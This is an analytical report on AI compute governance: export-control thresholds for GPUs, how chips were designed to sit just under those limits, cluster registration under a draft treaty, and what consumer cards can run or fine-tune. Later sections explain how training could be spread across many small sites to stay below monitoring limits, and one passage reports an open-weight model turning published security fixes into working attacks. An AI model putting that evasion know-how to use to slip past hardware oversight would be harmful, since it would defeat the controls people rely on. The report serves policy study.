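# Can regulators tell unregistered consumer hardware from licensed AI compute?

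## What a regulator would have to know

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that AI systems run on. "Compute" means processing capacity and, by extension, the machines that supply it. Most of those machines rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Engineers built GPUs to draw video game graphics, but they also suit AI. Nvidia sells consumer GPUs, such as the RTX 5090, for gaming computers and personal workstations, and data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, for servers. The data-centre GPUs have larger, faster memory and fast links to other chips, but both do the same kind of arithmetic.

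That similarity makes it hard to regulate one and leave the other alone. A regulator of AI hardware would have to know which machines its rules cover, who has them, where they are, and what the owners run on them. Many proposals largely assume the regulator has this knowledge. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) criticizes policy writers for invoking technical mechanisms without asking whether engineers can build them, at what cost, or against which adversary.

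### Training, inference and the case for chips

Training produces a model, or changes an existing one, by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference is running a finished model, as when someone types a question and the hardware computes a reply. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, written FLOP. A processor that did 10^15 operations every second without pause would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, one of the thresholds now in law. Ten thousand such processors would take less than twelve days if they could share the work perfectly.

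Training the most capable ("frontier") models therefore takes very large installations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, and says a cluster of only a few GPUs can run the trained model. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, allow perhaps a few dozen chips for one running copy. On either estimate, training takes at least a few hundred times as many chips as running a copy. A regulator therefore has few places to watch when supervising the training of frontier models, but may have a great many when trying to control the use of a model whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download.

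Inference still takes up most of the world's AI hardware, because popular services answer so many people at once. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload, according to Sastry and colleagues. A data centre full of busy AI chips is therefore not evidence of training.

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people, for four reasons. First, large installations are easy to detect, since a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm spreads at almost no cost, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Third, inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Fourth, very few firms make them.

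The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge gives figures from the same study in *A major new 19-author report argues that governing computing power*. Several steps in the supply chain have fewer than three suppliers, and data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022. The 2022 figure is four years old and measures chips, not capacity. It still explains much of the idea's appeal, since a narrow rule could leave nearly all electronics alone.

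The case is strongest for industrial compute. Gaming cards are physical and in principle countable, just like H100s, but twenty of them in a back office don't need a new substation or planning permit. Sastry and colleagues do not want to govern them anyway. LCFI summarises their first principle as excluding small-scale AI compute, such as the GPU in a games console or a small academic cluster.

Sastry and colleagues set out critics' other worries alongside their own case. Licensing large amounts of compute could keep new competitors out, concentrate power, or let the biggest companies capture their regulator. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. A government record of who holds which chips would be an obvious target for spies.

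### Registered, licensed, undeclared, or outside the rules

Hardware is registered if an authority has its identity, owner and location on record. Licensed compute is registered hardware whose owner also has permission for a stated use, place or customer. Unregistered hardware is undeclared if its owner had a legal duty to register it, and outside the rules otherwise.

A company might hold a licence to run a server hall with thousands of data-centre GPUs, while a small firm keeps twenty gaming cards in a back room and a student has one card in a bedroom PC.

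Suppose their country required the registration of every data-centre GPU. The hall would be on the register, but the firm and the student would not, because the rule wouldn't cover their hardware. Now suppose the legislature changed the rule to cover any site above a certain total capacity, whatever chips it used. If the cut-off were low enough, the firm would have to register. If it didn't, its cards would become undeclared hardware even though nobody had bought or moved any. The student would still not have to register.

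Most home computers are in the student's position. They are unregistered because no rule requires their owners to register them. An authority that treated every one of them as hidden would be pursuing millions of people who had broken no rule.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The main obligations in force apply to shipping advanced chips and developing very large models, not to owning a computer.

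US export licences apply to the movement of chips. Until November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and certain other states. On 19 November, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers these controls, took effect. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also created a licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. This requirement comes closer to licensing use, because it depends on who the data centre's customers are.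 But an American company that buys chips and installs them in the US for American customers doesn't need any of these licences, because it hasn't exported anything.

Developers' duties depend first on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class with systemic risk and gives its provider extra obligations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers above that threshold must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual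 revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Neither threshold depends on who owns the chips, and no regulator has an instrument that can read the total off the hardware. Ansari points out that such thresholds rely on figures developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every run. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and in doing so to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

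No country appears to license the ownership of AI hardware itself, although this is hard to confirm. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did require companies to report any very large computing clusters they possessed, including their location and total capacity, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November that the government was considering a law to oversee data centres, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Operators would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. The minister later narrowed the GPU requirement to those under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The digital ministry expects to bring its data-centre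 bill to Parliament in 2027. The disclosure duty would apply to data centres, so a Malaysian student with a gaming card would not have to declare it.

The Chip Security Act, now under consideration in Washington, would require a way of knowing where exported AI chips are. Congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, though Congress had yet to pass the package. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require operators of advanced processors to hold a licence and each processor to verify that licence before connecting. He described the plan to MIT Technology Review, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) repeats that account. Of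 the current proposals, Foster's comes closest to requiring a licence simply to have the hardware, but he has only announced it so far.

### Seven premises

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a plan with three steps: locate the AI chips, exclude the facilities that could not support a large training run, and verify that the rest are not carrying one out. The plan was written for rival states, but a domestic regulator would follow much the same steps. For the regulator to succeed, seven things have to be true.

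1. Legislators can draw a workable line between the hardware they want to cover and the hardware they do not. US export rules do this with measures of chip performance. The line has to make sense for the firm with twenty cards as well as for the hall and the student, and it has to survive each year's new products.

2. What falls below the line matters little. Barnett states this as two conditions for any training threshold: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous.

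3. Registered devices can prove what they are. A serial number on a form says little about the chip in the rack, so proposals rely on attestation, a signed report from the device about its own identity and firmware, or else on inspectors who visit and count.

4. The authority can find undeclared devices. Scher and Thiergart would follow chips outward from the factory and not depend on spotting secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, a covert site may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several locations.

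5. Someone can recognise forbidden work. The licensed hall may lawfully answer customers' questions all day and unlawfully train a model at night on the same chips. A monitor has to tell the difference, preferably without reading the company's code and data.

6. Older equipment comes into the system or ages out of it. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips that manufacturers have already sold and distributed. A safeguard built into next year's chips does nothing about the ones now in the hall, let alone those on the second-hand market.

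7. The authority has the legal powers and the staff. Malaysia's trade ministry, with its disclosure rules already announced, told a newspaper in November that it did not yet have details of data-centre operators' customers in China, The Straits Times reported. An analyst quoted there added that companies which only rent out space and power may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

A regulator can sometimes make up for a weak answer on one point with a stronger one on another. For example, inspectors who can enter a data center need less from the chips' own reports. Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But access to the data center cannot make up for a mistake about whether small machines matter.

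If small machines do not matter, nobody needs to search homes. The authority can leave the student alone, and probably the firm too, because nothing they could do with their cards would defeat the purpose of the rule. "Finding undeclared hardware" then means finding large clusters, which is hard but bounded work because they use a lot of power and require thousands of chips that somebody had to sell. If small machines do matter, the authority would have to search private premises on a scale that few people have proposed, and privacy objections alone might prevent it.

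The answer can also change over time while the hardware stays the same. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by threefold to sixtyfold a year in the estimates Barnett collects. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, and in under seven months at the fastest. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a date, but even at the slowest rate a fixed compute threshold protects less each year. In Barnett's limiting case, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, and he thinks governing AI through compute would then probably become infeasible.

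Much also depends on what the authority is trying to prevent. One gaming card is irrelevant to training a new frontier model, and twenty are nearly irrelevant. Small numbers of cards matter much more if the aim is to stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists, because running a model takes so few chips. Barnett expects that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters capable of running the model, and he warns that containment might be prohibitively difficult. The rules could then cover the firm's back room, and whether they covered the student's bedroom would depend on how good a model one card can run.

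## Where the law separates consumer cards from AI chips

US export controls separate AI chips from other processors in entry 3A090 of the BIS control list. The entry combines a calculation of a chip's speed with a judgement about what its maker designed or marketed it for. The calculation alone groups the fastest gaming cards with the H100, so treating them differently depends on the judgement.

### Total processing performance

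The calculation gives a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. AI chips typically work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from moving a chip across the legal threshold just by quoting a different number format. If formats give different results, the highest one counts.

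*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in a draft treaty and applies it to the H100. That chip does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the formula gives 989 × 16 = 15,824.

Calculating a gaming card's TPP requires halving the speed Nvidia advertises. That speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because enough of the numbers are zero, which the TPP formula doesn't count. For the RTX 4090, Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Half of that is 660.5, and multiplying by the 8 bits gives a TPP of 5,284. For the RTX 5090, it advertises 3,352 trillion at 4 bits, so the TPP is 1,676 × 4, or 6,704.

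| Card | Trillion operations per second, without sparsity | Bit length | TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (data centre) | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 80 GB |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 32 GB |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.5 | 8 | 5,284 | 24 GB |
| A100 (data centre) | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 40 or 80 GB |
| RTX 5090 D (gaming, China) | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 32 GB |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming, China) | 588.5 | 8 | 4,708 | 24 GB |

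Paragraph .a of the entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The RTX 5090 exceeds it by 40 per cent and the RTX 4090 by 10 per cent.

No single threshold can separate the gaming cards from both data-centre chips, because the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU before the H100, scores lower than either gaming card. A threshold high enough to exempt the RTX 4090 would also exempt the A100.

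The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could sell several small, efficient chips that each stayed under 4,800 for the customer to join up. Paragraph .a therefore also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 5.92. Paragraph .b covers two weaker combinations, both with a density below 5.92. The first is a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and the second is a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

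Density doesn't separate gaming cards from data-centre chips either. The H100 has a density of about 19, the RTX 5090 about 8.9 and the RTX 4090 about 8.7. Even the RTX 4080, a cheaper gaming card with a TPP of about 3,100, has a density above 8. It is exempt because a note to the entry excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres.

BIS has amended the entry several times. In October 2023, Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an older list of criteria with paragraphs .a and .b. In February 2025, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry again. The TPP formula has remained through these changes. Under licensing instructions carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces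 trade regulations, applicants still follow the notes in 3A090 to calculate TPP, and add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment.

### "Designed or marketed for use in a datacenter"

A gaming card above 4,800 is a controlled item, but its exporter often doesn't need to apply for a licence. Section 740.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, as it stood in December 2025, contains two licence exceptions for such cards and for computers containing them. Neither exception covers a chip that meets the limits in paragraph .a and is "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter".

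One exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers most of the world. Exporters using it generally need a written purchase order but don't have to notify BIS in advance. The other, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), covers China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered there. Exporters using it must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment.

The notification must include the card's TPP, density and memory bandwidth, and a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed it. The exporter must also say whether the cards are going into a computing cluster. If they are, BIS asks for the cluster's total TPP and who will use it, including customers who rent it through a cloud service. A buyer's plans can therefore matter, even though a card's legal category depends on the maker's plans for it.

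NAC works more like a short licence review than an exemption. Exporters file the notice on the ordinary export licence application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License exceptions*, and the agency can reply that they need a licence. McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, warned exporters not to assume approval would be routine. Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China in late 2023 and designed a slower replacement, which suggests it wasn't counting on the exception.

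Advanced Computing Authorized also covers transfers within China and the other embargoed countries. Once a card is lawfully in China, a later sale there requires a purchase order but no new notice, unless another rule restricts the buyer or the use. BIS might therefore know about only the first customer.

The wording is weak because a card designed and marketed for gamers stays in the same category even when its owner installs it in a server rack. It also sets no upper speed limit, so a future gaming card as fast as an H100 would meet the terms of the exception. BIS can, however, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice.

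A BIS interim rule in the Federal Register (2025) tightened the test at the manufacturing stage by requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a covered data-centre chip. An approved designer can overcome that presumption, as can evidence from an approved packaging company or a transistor count below a set limit. The rule makes it harder for an unknown firm to order AI chips under an innocent description. It has much less effect on a well-known designer like Nvidia, whose gaming cards are the difficult cases.

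Still, there may be no better wording. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* recommended keeping the distinction for now because IAPS knew of no technical definition that chip designers could not work around.

### Cards built to fit the threshold

Nvidia responded to the limit by making cards for China that fall just below it. The RTX 4090 D, announced in December 2023, has about 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090, which brings its TPP to 4,708. The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025 at 4,750, 1 per cent below the threshold of 4,800. Because neither card is for data centres, the entry does not cover cards below that threshold, whatever their density.

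The 5090 D kept the ordinary 5090's 32 GB of memory, memory bandwidth and full number of general-purpose cores. The main difference was a cut of about 29 per cent in advertised AI arithmetic performance. The two cards may perform almost identically on jobs that depend more on memory than on arithmetic. After the US government began restricting chips by memory bandwidth as well, Nvidia released a second version with 24 GB of memory and a quarter less bandwidth.

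The same thing had already happened with data-centre chips. The original 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's links to 400 GB a second, kept its processing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400 in paragraph .b, but more memory than an H100. The government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in 2025.

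Nvidia designed its chips to meet the limit, as carmakers do with engine-size taxes, and this was not legally evasion. The controls did reduce whatever they measured, but AI work depends on several properties at once, so a designer can give up the measured one and keep the rest.

Regulators also fit thresholds to products. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing some chip exports to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published speed for the MI325X gives a TPP of about 20,900. Officials probably decided which chips to let through and then set the TPP limit to fit them.

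### What an inspector could check on the card

Gaming and data-centre cards differ physically. An H100 has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, that moves about 3,350 GB a second. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of graphics memory (GDDR), on the surrounding circuit board, that moves about 1,790 GB a second. H100s in the same server can exchange data over dedicated links at 900 GB a second. RTX 4090s and 5090s have no such links and must use the computer's ordinary expansion slots, which are several times slower.

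Memory type is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector could read it off the model number. But a rule based on memory type or dedicated links would treat Nvidia's L40S as a consumer card. The L40S is a data-centre product, although it has 48 GB of graphics memory, no dedicated links and the same processor design as the RTX 4090.

Memory size, memory bandwidth and link speed are better candidates, because a regulator can set a limit for each and check it against a data sheet or a benchmark. The January 2026 rule already uses memory bandwidth. A maker can quickly trim a single property to get under a limit, as happened with the A800. A rule that limited several properties together would leave less room for such redesigns, but its definition would be more complicated and would need revising as gaming cards improved.

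Attestation would be a poor way to tell consumer cards from AI chips. The H100 supports it, and Nvidia's gaming cards do not. But Nvidia introduced this form of attestation with the H100 generation, so a chip without it could be a gaming card or an older data-centre chip. Attestation is more useful for checking a device that is already on a register.

IAPS notes that Nvidia's driver licence forbids the use of its consumer cards in data centres. The licence is a private contract between Nvidia and the user, and it leaves no trace on the hardware. A regulator could treat it as evidence of how Nvidia markets the card, which would help in applying the law's existing wording but wouldn't replace it.

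### Counting clusters instead of chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which no government has adopted, mostly avoids having to separate consumer cards from AI chips. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They count any hardware an owner could configure to train or run AI, even if it was built for another purpose, and ask how much of it is in one place.

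The treaty would require registration and monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", which means a set of chips with a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the totals for 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are physically together, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on one job.

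Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. It would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other identifiers where available. Broken or surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 as the threshold partly because few individuals own that much hardware. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They also wanted to limit what an unmonitored site could train. At half their theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts monitoring training runs, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which the treaty bans them. A lower threshold would restrict more but be harder to enforce. They think a site with 10,000 chips would be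 fairly easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

The scheme needs no special treatment for gaming cards. Measured by TPP, an RTX 5090 is about 0.42 of an H100 and an RTX 4090 about a third, so a covered cluster would take 38 RTX 5090s or 48 RTX 4090s. A student with one card is far below the limit. A firm with twenty RTX 5090s has the equivalent of about 8.5 H100s and is also below it, but Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100 equivalents, in which case the firm would have to register.

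The memory limit exists because a limit on speed alone leaves a gap. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who spreads a training run over many sites, each below 16 H100-equivalents. He estimated that such a run could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million of hardware, and California's 10^26 with $3.8 billion. He extrapolated these figures from experiments with at most 16 linked copies of a model to runs with thousands of sites, so they are rough, especially the larger one. He is more confident that such runs could pass the thresholds than he is in the cost estimates.

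A model must fit in the available memory, so a memory limit restricts the size of model that a small site can help to train. Some chips have so much memory for their speed that a site just within the computing limit could have 4,000 GB, over three times as much as 16 H100s. Rahman presents the memory limit as an amendment to the treaty, and the treaty's published definition now includes such a limit. He expects the limit, combined with chip tracking, to make evasion substantially more expensive. Barnett also lists a memory cap as a possible response, and says that if it failed, governments could reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

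### Four hard cases

If the firm moved its twenty gaming cards from desktop computers into servers, their status under the export rules would not change, because their design and marketing would be the same. If the firm were in China and had not yet bought the cards, the exporter would have to disclose the planned cluster, and BIS could demand a licence. Under a cluster rule, the casing doesn't matter. Four servers with eight RTX 5090s each would stay below 16 H100-equivalents, and a fifth would take the total to about 17. This result seems more sensible because it depends on capacity rather than on how the cards are labelled.

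Desktop computers whose main and graphics processors share a large pool of memory are harder to classify. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop for AI developers, has 128 GB, more than an H100, but its advertised speed gives a TPP of only about 2,000. It appears to fall outside the export entry because its chip is slow and not for data centres. Eleven of them in one office would have 1,408 GB, enough to form a covered cluster under the treaty, although their combined computing capacity would be only about that of 1.4 H100s. Apple introduced a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB in 2025, and three with that much memory would also form a covered cluster.

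Whether they would count depends on whether "accelerator memory" includes memory that a graphics processor shares with the rest of the computer, which the treaty's definition does not settle. Excluding shared memory would exempt machines that can hold very large models, but counting all of it would put some ordinary design studios on an international register. A regulator could apply the memory limit only to machines above a minimum computing capacity, but hardware designers could then keep their products below that minimum.

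A rendering farm is a room full of graphics cards that produces images for films or architects. One with 100 RTX 4090s has the computing power of about 33 H100s and 2,400 GB of memory, so it would have to register even if nobody had ever run an AI model on it. A farm using these 24 GB cards would cross the computing limit at 48 cards and the 1,280 GB memory limit at 54, so Rahman's claim that farms using GDDR cards fall below the memory limit holds only for small ones. The treaty would let the owner keep rendering, but under monitoring. The US export rules would not affect a US farm that bought its cards domestically.

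Whether the treaty covers a university laboratory depends on which chips are counted together. A laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each has exactly 16, and the treaty covers only clusters above that. A third server would bring it in. Read literally, the treaty would also cover the laboratory if there were a single gaming PC down the corridor, because chips in the same place count together. For the same reason, two departments that share a building might own one covered cluster without knowing about each other's servers.

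The memory limit would require other laboratories to register sooner. An H200 has roughly the same processing speed as an H100 but 141 GB of memory, so ten of them exceed 1,280 GB. A laboratory with two eight-chip H200 servers would have to register, while one with the same number of H100s would not. Sastry and colleagues wanted to leave small academic clusters alone. To do that, a treaty would need either a higher limit or a specific exemption, which someone would have to police.

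Cluster rules produce odd results near the threshold, but they come closer to regulating what matters for training, which is how much capacity someone can use together. They also need more information, because an exporter can calculate a card's TPP before it leaves the factory, but nobody can tell from the card whether it will be used alone or in a cluster.

### A form at the shop counter

Retail sales are one possible source of that information. The treaty asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a single RTX 5090 falls well below that. Buying three at once would exceed the threshold, but buying them separately might not attract attention.

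At least one American shop has started to collect buyers' details anyway. A customer of the electronics retailer Micro Center in Tustin, California, reported having to sign a declaration to buy a workstation with an RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*. The form required the buyer's full name, address, contact details and government photo ID, as well as the actual end user, the intended use and the installation location. It also ruled out sale to anyone who intended the product to leave the United States, whatever the destination. This restriction goes further than the export regulations, which allow such cards to go to most countries without advance notice.

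The account is based on one customer's Reddit post. Others replied that the chain had not asked them for anything similar, though one described a longer form at another shop, Central Computers, the previous summer. Micro Center did not explain the policy. Tom's Hardware suggested that it might deter casual resellers of high-end cards.

The form had no space for the card's serial number. Unless the shop records it elsewhere, an investigator who finds an RTX 5090 in a server abroad cannot match it to the declaration, and one who visits the address on the form cannot tell whether the card there is the one the customer bought.

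## What AI work consumer hardware can do

The customer in Tustin had to declare an intended use for the RTX 5090. According to the latest measurement, from August 2025, one such card can run AI models roughly as good as the best in the world were six to twelve months earlier. Its owner can also adapt a model to a new purpose, but no single card can train a frontier model. The premise that small machines matter little therefore holds for frontier training but not for using existing models.

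### Fitting a model into 32 GB

To run a model at a useful speed, a card has to hold all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in memory. The space they need depends on how many there are and how many bits the owner uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its roughly 33 billion parameters. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a common format for published models, they take up 66 GB, about twice the RTX 5090's 32 GB of memory. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits reduces the total to 33 GB, still slightly too much. At 4 bits, the parameters take up 16.5 GB, leaving about 15 GB for everything else, mainly a record of the conversation so far. Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, though usually not much at 4 bits.

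| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 15 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The card has to read all 16.5 GB to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. An RTX 5090 reads up to 1,790 GB a second, so it can produce at most about 108 tokens a second for a single user, which is still faster than most people read.

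The firm's twenty RTX 5090s have 640 GB of memory in total. DeepSeek V3 at 4 bits would fit on eleven of them, or on a single Mac Studio with 512 GB. The slow links between gaming cards matter less for running a model than for training one, because when running a model the cards only have to pass along intermediate results for each token.

People with one card each can also pool their cards over the internet. BigScience's *Petals* is free software that loads part of a large model onto each volunteer's machine. It supports models of up to 405 billion parameters but is slow, generating at most 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B.

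### How far one card lags behind the frontier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. For the RTX 5090, it included models with up to 40 billion parameters. The consumer-card models were seven months behind on two benchmarks, six on a third and twelve on a fourth. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 85 per cent.

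The true lag may be longer. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models in general were about four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. That difference is consistent with such tuning.

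The figure is also old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, included no newer measurement of consumer cards as of late November 2026. If the lag has stayed the same, I estimate that a gaming card can now run models that match the frontier models of some point between December 2025 and June 2026. Small models may, however, have fallen further behind on long or difficult tasks.

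The best open-weight models of any size have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, according to a newer figure from Epoch AI. This figure doesn't apply to gaming cards, because a leading open-weight model may need ten or more of them. The institute puts the general lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

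These lags depend on somebody with a large cluster training a model and publishing it. A card owner can't close the gap alone. But once a model is public, the owner can use it without a cluster, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

One card serves only one or a few users, so running thousands of copies at once would still take a lot of hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that many small deployments in different places might together use as much compute as one large deployment, without any of them becoming big enough to detect. This is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than measurement.

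### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on much less data. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens to make it work as a chatbot.

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, the original training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the fine-tuning about 6.5 × 10^21, a little over 1 per cent as much. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let at most sixteen H100s stay off the register. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, sixteen H100s would need 2.4 years for the original training and about twelve days for the fine-tuning. The treaty would ban fine-tuning only above 10^23 FLOP, about fifteen times what the chatbot needed.

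Memory is often a bigger obstacle than time. Full training stores several other numbers alongside each parameter, including the latest adjustment and running averages of past ones. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 528 GB for Qwen3-32B. Methods that need less memory freeze the original parameters in 4-bit form and train only a small set of added ones. With these methods, one gaming card can fine-tune a model of around 30 billion parameters, at least for modest jobs.

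Larger fine-tuning jobs now also run over the internet. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36-billion-parameter model that the company fine-tuned on machines in several data centres, connected over the open internet. The finished model fits on ordinary GPUs.

Another approach, reinforcement learning, has a model attempt many problems and then adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, so scattered machines can do it. Prime Intellect, a company that organises training across scattered machines, used more than 800 of them to produce attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These machines used four times as much compute as the ones that adjusted the model.

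Fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody else has already trained, so the fine-tuner gets most of the model's ability without doing the large training run. A regulator can reasonably ignore a small firm that fine-tunes a harmless model, but the firm's hardware and electricity use would look much the same if it fine-tuned a dangerous one.

### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to give each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every batch, each copy produces its own gradient, a list of proposed adjustments with one entry per parameter. The copies have to average their gradients before the next batch, or their parameters will diverge.

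Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over a 60-megabit-per-second home connection. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the model's training needed roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years. The dedicated links between H100s in one server are 120,000 times faster than that connection.

Distributed low-communication training, or DiLoCo, gets around the problem by making exchanges rare. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had every site start from the same shared model and train on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. At the end of the round, each site calculates how far its copy has moved:

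site's change = shared model at the start − site's model at the end

The system averages the changes from all the sites and updates the shared model with the result. The update has momentum, so changes that point in the same direction each round build up. Each site then downloads the new shared model and starts the next round.

Douillard and colleagues trained a model across eight sites and matched ordinary training on a standard collection of web text, with 500 times less communication. Later methods also shrink each message, by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. Others send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't sit idle.

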